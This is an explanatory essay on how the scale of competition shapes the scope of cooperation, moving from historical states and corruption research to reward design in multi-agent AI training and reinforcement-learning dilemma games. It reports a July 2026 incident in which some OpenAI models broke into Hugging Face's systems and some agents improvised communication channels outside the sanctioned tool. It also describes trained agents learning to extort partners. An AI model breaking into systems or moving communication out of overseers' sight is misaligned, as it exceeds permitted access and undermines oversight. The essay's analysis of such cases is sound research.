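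Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) simulated this process in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 km across and started with an independent community in every square that had farming. Each community had a list of "ultrasocial" traits, the norms and institutions that support large-scale cooperation. Communities could gain these traits but lost them much more easily.

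Communities could also conquer one another. Larger states with more ultrasocial traits were more likely to win, and a defeated community sometimes copied the winner's traits. Better military technology made this copying more likely, and mountains made conquest harder. The technology started next to the Eurasian steppe, where nomads fought on horseback, and spread outwards.

The researchers compared the results with maps of actual large states between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when such states existed. With the spread of military technology removed, it accounted for 16%. The full comparison included 7,941 data points, but neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire, so there were far fewer independent cases.

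In a wider test, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) analysed 373 societies from between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, using Seshat, a databank of historical societies. The researchers tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes, including irrigation, markets, class divisions and moralizing gods. Only agriculture and conflict with other societies consistently predicted larger populations and territories, deeper hierarchies and more specialised governments. The joint spread of iron and cavalry was the strongest predictor.

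Some cases don't fit well. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, a review essay on Turchin's latest book, Scheidel (2026) points to the Inca, who built a vast and diverse empire without horses, and he thinks llamas do little to explain it. The evidence is also less varied than the number of papers suggests. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity reviewed in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* used Seshat, so a mistake in that databank could affect most of them.

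Of the four explanations, this one best fits the idea that the scale of competition determines the scope of cooperation. As war came to select among larger societies, people lived and worked together in larger societies. But Turchin and colleagues measured the size and organisation of states, not how willing their inhabitants were to help each other, and an emperor can hold a large territory together by force. The Complexity Science Hub, where Turchin works, says in its summary of the book that competition led to oppression and inequality as well as to institutions that improve welfare. Markets and gods did not predict the size of states, but they could still make individuals fairer.

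### When smaller loyalties undermine larger ones

A person can belong to a family, a clan, a firm and a country at once, and helping one may harm another. The behavioural scientist Michael Muthukrishna argues that much corruption is cooperation on too small a scale. An official who gives a cousin a job is helping a relative, and someone who hides a friend's fraud is being loyal, but both weaken the institutions that a larger group depends on.

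Suppose a country has 100 citizens in ten clans of ten, and one citizen has 10 coins. Coins paid into a clan fund grow by half, and the clan's ten members share the result. Coins paid into a national fund triple, and all 100 citizens share them.

| What the citizen does with 10 coins | Citizen receives | Whole clan receives | Whole country receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 10 | 10 | 10 |
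| Pays into the clan fund | 1.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Pays into the national fund | 0.3 | 3 | 30 |

Paying into the clan fund is generous, because the giver gets back only 1.5 of the 10 coins. Competition between clans would favour this generosity, but the country ends up with half of what the national fund would have produced. Teaching citizens to be less selfish would not solve the problem if they gave to their clan.

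In their 2013 paper, Turchin and colleagues note that a group whose members trust everyone can be exploited by a group whose members cooperate only with each other, such as an ethnic mafia. Schulz and colleagues found a related pattern in business, where executives in countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to report that relatives held senior posts.

*Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory version of the problem. Players could contribute to a shared fund, and a leader could punish those who gave too little, which usually encourages people to contribute. When players could also bribe the leader, the two could cooperate at everyone else's expense, and contributions fell by about 25%. Giving leaders more power to punish then reduced contributions further, although it normally raises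 them.

These results complicate any prediction based on a single unit of selection. Families, clans and states compete at the same time, and their members may learn conflicting loyalties. Competition between states can favour impartial officials while competition between families still favours nepotism, so the scope of an official's cooperation depends on which pressure is stronger.

### Concern for foreigners and animals

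War between states might explain why people help their fellow citizens, but not why they would help citizens of a rival state. After banning its own ships from the Atlantic slave trade in 1807, Britain spent decades suppressing the trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. Competition between states should have discouraged such a large sacrifice for outsiders.

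The philosopher Peter Singer attributes this kind of concern to reasoning. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he agrees that altruism began with relatives and partners who could return a favour. But people who live together have to justify their actions to each other. "Because it benefits me" will not persuade the rest of the group, so people look for reasons that anyone in the group could accept. Once they accept that their own interests count no more than their neighbour's, they can ask why the interests of people in the next valley should count less. Singer finds no good answer to this question, or to the same question about animals that can suffer. He compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who starts may be carried further than they intended.

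On this account, the ability to reason could have evolved because it helped people solve problems in small groups, and later led them to conclusions that competition had not rewarded. The scale of selection would then explain where altruism started but would not limit how far it could spread. The obvious objection is that people are good at inventing reasons for what they already want to do. Slaveholders wrote long defences of slavery, and a philosopher's argument may follow a change in feeling rather than cause it.

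A classroom experiment gives Singer some support. For *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 university students to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The students read a philosophy article, could watch a video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion. Among students whose campus food purchases the researchers could trace, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the class on meat and stayed at 52% after the class on charitable giving. The researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments, the video or the discussion caused the change, so the experiment shows that teaching can widen concern but not that reasoning alone does.

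The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell doubt that good arguments are enough to widen moral concern. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they propose that people evolved to develop a morality that excludes outsiders when disease, scarcity or attack by other groups is a serious danger, but can develop concern for foreigners and animals when these threats recede and institutions keep people safe. Many traits depend on conditions in this way. For example, some water fleas grow protective helmets only if they detect chemicals from predators.

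If Buchanan and Powell are right, competition among our ancestors left us with sympathies whose breadth depends on conditions, so the same person could have grown up caring about few people or many. To predict whom someone will help, we would need to know about present dangers as well as past selection. Political leaders could also make people less inclusive by persuading them that outsiders are dangerous, whether or not that is true.

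British abolition fits this account only partly. Abolitionists ran huge petition campaigns against the slave trade in 1788 and 1792, when Britain was at peace. The movement lost momentum after war with France began in 1793, as Buchanan and Powell would expect. But Parliament banned the trade in 1807, during the war against Napoleon. The arguments and the organisations that promoted them had outlasted the conditions in which they first attracted mass support, which is closer to what Singer would predict.

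War may widen cooperation within a group and narrow it towards outsiders, so Buchanan and Powell need not disagree with Turchin. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies of war survivors. People who had experienced more violence were usually more cooperative in their own communities afterwards, and some studies suggested the effect was strongest towards members of their own group. These changes appeared within a lifetime, too quickly for selection between societies to have produced a new disposition in the survivors.

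## What model training rewards and copies

AI developers choose the reward and can train the same model twice with a single difference between the runs, whereas nobody can rerun the history of Europe's states under a different rule for which ones survive. Developers' experiments can therefore show how much of the evolutionary argument carries over to AI training.

What a language model writes depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, each with its own task and context. These copies, called instances, share the same weights, so they resemble clones. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so under Hamilton's rule they should help each other whenever the receiver gains more than the giver loses. Whether training makes instances help each other depends on how it assigns credit for success.

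### Four kinds of selection

Selection needs variation, a measure of success, and a way to copy or strengthen the variants that score well on it. At least four processes in AI development fit this description.

| Process | What varies | What it copies or strengthens | What counts as success | Who competes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates to one set of weights | The actions a model happens to take | The tendency to take an action | Training reward | Usually other attempts at the same problem |
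| Population-based training | Several models trained side by side | A whole model | A score the developer chooses | The other models in the population |
| A developer's choice between models | Versions and candidate models | A whole model | Tests, running costs and safety reviews | The developer's other models |
| Adoption by users | Products on the market | The number of instances running | Usefulness and price | Models from every developer |

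A gradient update, the basic step of reinforcement learning, shifts the weights slightly after each batch of attempts. Instances have no offspring and affect later instances only through their contribution to the next update, but every later instance has the tendencies that the update strengthened. Behaviour varies between attempts because the model chooses tokens partly by chance, so an update can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. A model trained on much of the internet starts with a wide range of such behaviour, including many human ways of cooperating.

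Population-based training is closer to Muir's work with hens. The developer trains several models in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Each copy includes all of a model's dispositions, even those that contributed nothing to its score. If the score comes from several instances of one model working together, a model whose instances make sacrifices for each other can win, much as the cages of peaceful hens did.

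A developer who picks one model to release or build on also selects whole models, but from fewer candidates and for more reasons. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and any models derived from it, including instances that had taken no part in the break-in.

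Users also select models by deciding which ones to run and how many instances to pay for. This favours models that help paying customers, but does little to favour those that help bystanders or a rival company's AI. Users and developers choose among a few dozen models a year at most, whereas a single training run can contain thousands of updates, so updates are likely to have the most detailed influence on how instances treat each other.

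### What an update strengthens

Suppose that several agents share one set of weights. Agent *i* does *aᵢ*, which stands for everything it does in one attempt, with probability π(*aᵢ*), and earns a reward *Rᵢ*. To raise the total reward as fast as possible, the algorithm should move the weights along the gradient of the expected total. A standard result in reinforcement learning says that this gradient is

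∇E[Σᵢ Rᵢ] = Σᵢ E[∇log π(aᵢ) Rᵢ] + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ E[∇log π(aᵢ) Rⱼ]

Here ∇log π(*aᵢ*) is the change in the weights that would make agent *i*'s actions more likely. The terms with *Rᵢ* strengthen those of agent *i*'s actions that tend to go with a high reward for agent *i*, and the terms with *Rⱼ* strengthen those that tend to go with a high reward for another agent *j*. Each average is a covariance between behaviour and success, like the selection term in Price's equation.

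In independent learning, each agent learns only from its own reward and treats the others as part of its environment. The algorithm keeps the terms with *Rᵢ* and drops those with *Rⱼ*. If the agents share weights, it sums their contributions into one update, but it still multiplies each action only by the reward of the agent that took it. A sacrifice lowers that reward, so the update makes sacrifice rarer in all the agents.

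Hamilton's rule leads to a different prediction for animal clones because reproduction copies the whole genome. An animal that breeds after receiving help therefore passes on the gene for helping. But when a model instance earns a high reward after receiving help, the training update strengthens what that instance did, such as reading a message and finishing its own task. The helper's sacrifice gets no credit from that reward because the recipient did not make it.

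Training with shared weights would favour sacrifice if the algorithm accounted for how changing the weights changes every agent's behaviour. When the agents are interchangeable, each is as likely to receive help as to give it, so the full gradient of one agent's expected reward would point in the same direction as the gradient of the total reward. Independent learning omits the effect of the weights on the other agents' behaviour. A team reward restores the missing terms by weighting the update for every agent's actions by the total reward.

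Independent learning can still reinforce helpful behavior that later benefits the helper. For example, an agent's own reward rises if sharing a discovery prompts a teammate to send back something useful.

### Five agents and one sacrifice

Suppose five agents each have a 0.3 probability of solving their own problem, and each solution earns a reward of 1. One agent can give up on its problem to help the others. Its own probability then drops to 0, and that of each of the other four rises to 0.4. The expected number of solutions rises from 1.5 to 1.6.

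| Reward that the helper receives | Change in its expected reward if it makes the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| Its own result | −0.30 |
| The sum of all five results | +0.10 |
| The average of all five results | +0.02 |
| Its own result minus the average | −0.32 |

Developers can also mix individual and team rewards. If an agent receives (1 − *t*) times its own result plus *t* times the team average, the sacrifice changes its expected reward by

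−0.3(1 − t) + 0.02t = −0.3 + 0.32t

This is positive only when *t* exceeds 0.9375, or about 0.94. With an even mix, the helper still loses 0.14.

The threshold is so high because an agent's own result also counts towards the average. Under the mixed reward, a teammate's result counts *t*/(5 − 4*t*) times as much as the agent's own, and this ratio corresponds to relatedness in Hamilton's rule. The helper gives up 0.3 to provide 0.4 in total, so helping raises its reward only if the ratio exceeds 0.75. At an even mix (*t* = 0.5), the ratio is only one sixth. The threshold falls as the helper's loss shrinks, and would be *t* = 0.625 if the helper lost 0.1.

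The gain in this example also depends on exactly one agent helping. If each helper adds 0.1 to the chance of success of every agent still working, a second helper would give up its own 0.4 chance to add a combined 0.3 to the other three, and the expected total would fall back to 1.5. If the agents can't agree on who should help, their best strategy is for each to help one time in eight, which raises the expected total only to 1.53. A summed reward would therefore also reinforce any messages that let the agents settle on one helper.

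The drawback of a team reward is noise. In the example, the number of solutions typically differs from its average by about 1, which is ten times the effect of the sacrifice. Training needs many attempts to detect such a small effect. Until then, an idle member of a successful team gets as much credit as the agent that helped.

### Groups of answers and teams of agents

Many developers train language models with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Despite its name, it does not select teams. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the group is a set of answers that the model generates to one question. The algorithm gives answer *i* an advantage of

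Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / σ

where *R̄* is the average reward in the group and *σ* is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the tokens in an answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Older methods train a separate network to predict the reward, which takes extra memory and computation.

Suppose the model generates eight answers to a maths problem, and two are correct. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and has an advantage of 1.73. If a third answer is also correct, the advantage of each correct answer falls to 1.29. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others from the same prompt, so answers compete only within their group. This competition usually has no effect on cooperation, because the model produces each answer separately and one answer can't help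 or harm another.

If the agents could exchange messages, comparing each agent's reward with the group average would penalise help even more than independent learning does. The helper would lose its own reward and also raise the average that the algorithm subtracts from it. The last row of the table shows this loss as 0.32. Siblings competing inside one womb face the same penalty for helping each other.

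A team reward can strengthen cooperation only if the algorithm compares whole teams. If it compares teammates with each other, they all have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Griffin and colleagues created a similar situation when they took equal numbers of bacteria from every tube.

Teams also break the original method's assumption that the answers it compares respond to the same prompt. *Stronger-MAS* points out that prompts in a multi-agent system differ by role and by turn. A planner's first instruction and a programmer's third reply respond to different prompts, so the difference between their rewards is weak evidence of which agent did better.

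### A test with shared weights

The closest test of this argument is *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), which trained teams of four instances of a small language model. All four used the same weights, could message one another at any time, and had no assigned roles. Eight separate teams attempted each problem. The algorithm compared the teams' rewards and gave every token from every member of a team the same advantage. A team succeeded if at least one member found the answer, and lost up to a quarter of its reward for the tokens it used. Sending messages earned no reward in itself.

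In one task, each agent received a private number from 1 to 99, and the team had to return all four numbers in order. Ordering the numbers is easy once an agent has all four, but an agent that sends its number helps only its teammates. Jha and colleagues also trained a version in which each agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct, though the agents still shared weights and could send messages.

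Teams with a team reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for teams with individual rewards. During training, the individually rewarded agents increasingly read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing. By contrast, about 80% of the teams with a team reward settled on one broadcast from each agent. In a third version, a model trained to imitate successful teams succeeded only 35% of the time.

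The gap between 93% and 13% is strong evidence that sharing weights does not by itself make instances help each other. They withheld help even though sending a number takes only a few tokens. The experiment doesn't test whether a team reward would teach agents to give up something valuable.

The other task had no such conflict. Agents searched for the exit in separate copies of the same branching maze, and any of them could find it alone. Individual and team rewards worked about equally well in this task. Jha and colleagues explain that reports from teammates help each agent reach the exit and earn its own reward. This explains why agents read reports, but less clearly why they send them. Senders may benefit because their teammates then search elsewhere and report back. The agents had also started from demonstrations that included messages, and individual reward may have been too weak to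 remove the habit.

Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, on two tasks and with small models, so the exact percentages could change in another run. The number-sharing teams still did much better than the alternatives when teams had eight or twelve members, but all versions struggled with sixteen. The larger teams were still copies working on a shared task, and no agent had the chance to help an outsider, so the experiment shows how a team reward produces cooperation but not how far that cooperation extends.

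### How developers reward agents that work together

In August 2025, most products that combined several agents relied on instructions written by people. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) described one example, Anthropic's research tool, whose prompts specified each agent's role and how many agents to launch. The research institute predicted that developers would replace such prompts by training model instances to coordinate. Within six months, two teams had published systems trained to do this, using nearly opposite methods.

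Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can act as an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among subagents working in parallel. Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on earlier saved versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their results as part of the orchestrator's surroundings. The reward is

r = λ₁ r(parallel) + λ₂ r(finish) + r(performance)

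The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term gives a bonus for launching subagents, so that the orchestrator doesn't fall back on doing everything itself. The finish term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, because an orchestrator could otherwise collect the launch bonus by creating subagents with nothing useful to do. Training gradually reduces *λ₁* and *λ₂* to zero, leaving only the performance term.

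The Kimi Team kept the subagents fixed because the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did, and because training them together with the orchestrator was unstable. This stage therefore doesn't train subagents to be more helpful to each other or to the orchestrator. The orchestrator learns to make good use of copies of itself, which is different from learning to make sacrifices for them.

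*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a lead agent and its subagents together. The agents share one model and search the web to fill in large tables. The algorithm scores the final table and gives every token from every agent the same advantage. It also averages over the agents in each attempt, because the lead agent might otherwise learn to keep launching subagents without improving the answer. The system scored 40.0% on a test of broad searches, compared with 28.1% for a single-agent version. A single-agent model with nearly 170 times as many parameters scored 41.3%.

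Under this team reward, a subagent submits no answer of its own, so it has no individual score to sacrifice for the team. Training can strengthen its willingness to follow the lead agent's instructions whether or not it cares about the team's result. A subagent that cares about the result would behave differently from one that only follows instructions only if the instructions stopped helping the team. Ngo's proposal for planners and workers had the same structure and left open whether the workers would also obey people.

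The five-agent example is different because each agent has its own problem to give up. A developer could create that situation by giving several agents separate tasks, letting them communicate and rewarding them all for their total score. This training would favour an agent that abandoned its own task when helping the others would add more to the total. The agent might then do the same even when it is scored only on its own task.

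Published methods use many kinds of reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classifies 84 papers, products and benchmarks. Ten used one reward for the whole team, 15 combined several kinds of reward, and four rewarded agents individually. Many of the others did not involve training. Zhang, an independent researcher, chose the collection by hand and warns against treating the counts as representative of the whole field.

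The largest American developers have disclosed much less about how they train agents to cooperate. Zhang found that as of May 2026, public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two programming tools that can run several agents, did not reveal whether the companies had used reinforcement learning to train the agents to coordinate. OpenAI partly answered this question in its later report on the Hugging Face incident, where it said that it trains its most advanced models to communicate through a collaboration tool and to delegate work to subagents. It believes this training led some agents to improvise other ways of communicating when the tool was unavailable.

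In its account of this training, OpenAI does not say how it divided the reward among the agents. Outside researchers have suggested that a team reward explains why some agents gave up their own scores in July 2026, but the communication training could have used individual rewards, a shared reward for one task or a total across several tasks. To apply the five-agent calculation to those models, researchers would need to know whether each agent had its own score, how much its teammates' results counted and which attempts the algorithm compared.

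## Reinforcement learners in teams and with strangers

Researchers who train small agents in simple games usually publish exactly how they divide the reward. Some of these games also pair agents with partners from outside their team, so researchers can compare what training rewarded with whom the agents help.

### Evolving a motive to clean the river

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind combined learning with evolution to train a population of 50 agents, which played two games in groups of five. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if the nearby river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing, so each agent does best by picking apples while the others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and a bare patch never recovers. Each agent gains by picking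 quickly, but if they all do, the apples run out for good.

Every agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and could also have a small reward network. The reward network turned the recent scores of all five players into an internal reward, which training added to the agent's own points. An agent could therefore be rewarded for other players' apples. During its lifetime, an agent learned behaviour that raised its total reward. Over a longer period, evolution copied the more successful networks with small changes.

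The researchers varied which agents played together and how reward networks spread. Random matchmaking drew five agents at random, while assortative matchmaking grouped agents that had recently been about equally cooperative, judged in Cleanup by how much they had cleaned. An individual reward network belonged to one agent and spread according to that agent's score. A shared reward network went to all five players in a game and spread according to their combined score, but each player's policy network still spread according to that player's own score.

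| Matchmaking | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Poor in both games |
| Random | Individual | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | Poor in both games |
| Assortative | Individual | Good in both games |
| Random | Shared | Good in both games |

Hamilton's rule accounts for most of this pattern. Under random matchmaking, an agent that cleans for others is no more likely than others to have partners that clean, so relatedness is about zero. Assortative matchmaking raises relatedness, and a shared reward network raises it to 1, at least for the network itself, because every agent in the game has the same one. Griffin and colleagues' bacteria did best under similar conditions, when each tube held a single clone and the tubes competed. Assortative matchmaking had no effect without a reward network, presumably because cleaning still earned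 the cleaner no reward.

Agents also harmed each other more under individual selection. Players could give up 1 point to fine another player 50 points, and in Harvest, agents with individual reward networks did this more often than agents with the best kind of shared network.

Wang and colleagues note that their method differs from standard group selection because policy networks keep switching between reward networks. They compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm, which can spread independently of the success of any one person who holds it.

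The experiment shows how a motive to help can evolve, but it gives little evidence about whom agents with that motive would help. All the players came from the same population, and agents could not recognise a partner from an earlier game. A motive to help anyone nearby would have scored as well as a motive to help only agents with the same reward network.

### Teammates and rival teams

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, tested scope more directly. They divided 30 agents into equal teams and repeatedly paired them for a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its partner 2, 5 or 10 points, depending on the experiment. Each agent's reward was its team's average payoff. Agents could see which team a partner belonged to, but not which member it was or whether it had cooperated.

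The researchers tried every equal division, from two teams of fifteen to fifteen teams of two. A partner was equally likely to come from any team, so with five teams of six, one partner in five was a teammate. In that arrangement, agents quickly learned to help teammates whatever the benefit, but they helped members of other teams when the benefit was 5 and not when it was 2.

The table shows how one act of help changes the helper's reward in teams of six.

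| | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a teammate | +0.17 | +0.67 |
| Helping a member of another team | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Helping everyone alike, on average | −0.10 | 0 |
| Whom the agents learned to help | Teammates | Everyone |

Helping an outsider lowers the team's average by the same amount at either benefit level, because the whole benefit goes to another team. Agents could see team numbers, so they would always have earned the most by helping only teammates. The theory in the first section predicts that they would do this, but at a benefit of 5 they did not.

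Radke and colleagues calculated when an agent that doesn't know its partner's team would gain by helping. If *ν* is the probability that the partner is a teammate, *b* the benefit and *c* the cost, their condition is

ν ≥ 2c / (b + c)

At a benefit of 5, teammates would have to make up a third of all partners. With five teams they make up only a fifth, so by this formula the agents should have refused to help. But the formula assumes the helper bears the full cost of helping an outsider, and in the experiment the whole team shared that cost. With a shared cost, the condition becomes *ν* ≥ *c*/*b*, which is Hamilton's rule with *ν* as the relatedness. The threshold is then exactly one fifth, so agents that helped everyone alike would do no worse than agents that helped nobody.

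This makes the result with five teams less surprising, but it can't explain the result with fifteen teams of two. There, only one partner in fifteen was a teammate, and helping everyone alike lowered an agent's reward by about a third of a point per act. The agents still learned to help outsiders when the benefit was 5.

### Why help spread beyond the team

Direct reciprocity is an unlikely explanation. An agent never found out whether its partner had helped, so it could not reward generous teams or punish stingy ones. It trained on records containing only the partner's team, its own action and the reward.

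In a follow-up, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), Radke, Larson and Brecht suggest that sharing rewards made the results of an action less variable, and that games with teammates gave agents a strong signal in favour of cooperating. This lesson could plausibly have spread to outsiders because each agent used one neural network for its decisions about every team, so an update after a game with a teammate could also make it more likely to help an outsider. This would also fit the effect of the benefit, since helping a teammate raises the reward four times as much at a benefit of 5 as at a benefit of 2, while the loss from helping an outsider stays the same. Radke and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

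The follow-up used five teams of five and varied the cost of helping and the chance of meeting a teammate. It also mixed the team reward with each agent's own payoff. When the cost was 1, agents still cooperated widely even if a fifth of their reward came from their own payoff. Agents rewarded only for their own payoffs refused to help anyone. Cooperation became less common as the cost rose to 3.

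A different design produced no such spillover. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 agents a different string of six artificial genes. In each game, an agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff weighted by the share of genes they had in common. Agents could recognise one another and learned to cooperate only with partners whose genetic similarity to them exceeded *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

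These agents kept a table with a separate entry for each opponent, so what they learned with a close relative could not affect how they treated anyone else. Their rewards were also more precise, because each depended only on the two players in a game and not on a whole team. Either difference could explain why help stayed within the predicted limits. Giving Radke's agents separate tables while keeping the team reward could show whether the shared network caused the spillover.

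In a second experiment, Rosseau and colleagues removed recognition, so each agent had to treat all its partners alike. Agents then cooperated more when they were more likely to meet relatives. Evolution can also produce helping that depends on recognizing kin. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), simulated agents that could tell their own offspring from other infants evolved to feed their kin.

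Radke and colleagues also tested teams in Cleanup, with six agents. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more reward than a single team of six. The single team usually had four cleaners and two pickers, while the smaller teams together settled on two cleaners and four pickers. With three teams of two, one team often left the cleaning to the others. A clean river helps every picker, so an agent that cleans for its teammate also helps outsiders, whether or not it is disposed to help them.

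The prisoner's dilemma remains the better test, but agents met members of every other team throughout training, so the outsiders were not strangers. Each agent's network had one input for each team and could not represent a team the agent had never met. The experiment shows that agents can learn to help outsiders even when this hurts their own team, but not how they would treat strangers.

### From extortion to cooperation

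Agents can also learn to cooperate without any team reward. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) trained agents that were each rewarded only for their own points. Two agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could remember all earlier rounds. In each round, both earned 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 and the other lost 1.

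The researchers trained each agent against another learning agent in half of its games and against simple programs in the rest. Each program had its own fixed probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out which kind of partner they had from its moves alone.

Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect when the researchers either removed the simple programs from the pool or kept them but told each agent what kind of partner it faced.

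Weis and colleagues explain this with a chain of three steps, which they tested one at a time. They first trained an agent only against the simple programs, and it learned to identify a partner's strategy during a game and switch to the best response.

This flexibility leaves an agent open to extortion, in which a player makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the gain. Suppose an extortioner cooperates in three rounds out of four as long as its partner always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. By always cooperating, the partner averages 0.5 points a round, more than the 0 it would get from mutual defection, while the extortioner averages 1.25. When Weis and colleagues froze the flexible agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it.

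Finally, the researchers paired two extortioners and kept training both. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and each was flexible enough to respond. Cooperation rose within games, and training then increased it from one game to the next.

The two failed versions fit this account. An agent has no reason to learn to adapt during a game if its partners don't vary or if it already knows what it faces. Without that adaptation, its opponent has nothing to exploit, so neither extortion nor the cooperation that follows from it can develop.

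Both learning algorithms the researchers used led to cooperation in the full mixed pool. The last step was less reliable in isolation, where some pairs of extortioners trained with the more standard algorithm began to cooperate and later returned to defection. The agents were also small and played only one game, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to more complex agents.

The agents cooperated with partners that made it worthwhile, whatever group those partners belonged to. Once an agent recognised a simple program that didn't reciprocate, it usually defected. Defecting is also the best response to a partner that always cooperates, since it earns 2 points a round instead of 1. Over a whole game, the agents' cooperation is not a sacrifice, so it falls outside the scope of cooperation as defined here.

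### Learning to work with a new partner

Even an agent with the same goal as its partner may fail to coordinate with it. In self-play, a common training method, an agent trains with a copy of itself. The two copies may settle on a private convention, such as always walking clockwise around a table. That convention fails when the agent is paired with a partner that walks the other way.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game in which two agents earn a reward by moving to different green squares. One pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another learns the reverse. If red comes from one pair and blue from the other, they may both head for the same square. The usual remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Agents trained this way could work with new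 partners in the original game, but failed when the researchers moved the squares.

Jha and colleagues instead trained each agent with one partner, a copy of itself, and changed the starting positions and green squares in every game. In the original layout, which these agents had never seen, they earned 0.931 of the maximum reward with new partners. An agent that responded perfectly to its partner would have earned 0.955. The varied layouts seem to have kept the copies from relying on a fixed routine, so they learned to respond to each other's positions.

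The researchers then used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen to make and deliver onion soup. Their program could generate more than 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Agents trained on varied kitchens could work with new partners in 100 kitchens they had never seen. Two leading methods that trained on a single kitchen scored zero in those 100 kitchens.

The study also paired agents with 80 people in two difficult kitchens. Agents trained on varied kitchens scored higher with people than agents trained with a population of partners. Agents trained with a third method, which had practised in the test kitchens, scored higher still, but people rated them less cooperative. People found the agents trained on varied kitchens more adaptable and less frustrating, and bumped into them less often.

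Agents trained in varied surroundings can still develop private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler game in which both agents had to reach the same goal. Agents trained through self-play with varied goal locations did well in new locations with familiar partners, but much worse with new partners.

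Zhang and colleagues trained several agents by self-play in varied settings, then trained a new agent to work with all of them. They also trained it to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, this agent scored about twice as much as those trained on varied locations alone. In tests with 73 people, it outscored agents trained with five other methods in Overcooked.

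An agent can also try to identify a new partner's style during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that sorts playing styles into types and predicts what a partner of each type would do next. It then acts on the type whose predictions have been most accurate so far, and can switch to another type if the partner changes strategy. In a study with 119 people, teams with this agent scored higher than teams with either of two alternatives. The agent works only with partners that play somewhat like those in its training data.

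### Ability and willingness

In all these kitchens, both cooks receive the same reward for each soup, so an agent never has to accept a lower reward for its partner to get a higher one. The experiments therefore measure whether agents can coordinate with strangers, but not whether they would give up reward to help them.

Some of the behaviour looks considerate. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent inferred its partner's skill and adjusted to it. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add another. With a poorly trained partner, it made sure that at least one soup got started. Adjusting in this way is also the best way to earn the shared reward with an unreliable partner, so it doesn't show that the agent cares about its partner. Jha and colleagues' agents often moved out of people's way, but this sometimes lowered the score and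 therefore the reward for both cooks.

An agent can also use its ability to predict a new partner to exploit that partner. Weis and colleagues' extortioner did well because it could influence how its partner adapted. Jha and colleagues raise a related concern that training like theirs might produce a machine capable of harming strangers in many different situations. They say researchers have not studied this risk well and should investigate it.

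Poor coordination can also hide an agent's willingness to help. An agent that would give up points for a stranger may still block the stranger's path because it learned to walk in the opposite direction. A fair test would first confirm that the two can work together, then give them separate scores and let one sacrifice points to help the other. Radke's agents faced this kind of choice, but only with teams they already knew. The kitchen agents met strangers but never had to choose between their own reward and their partner's.

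## Populations of language-model agents under selection

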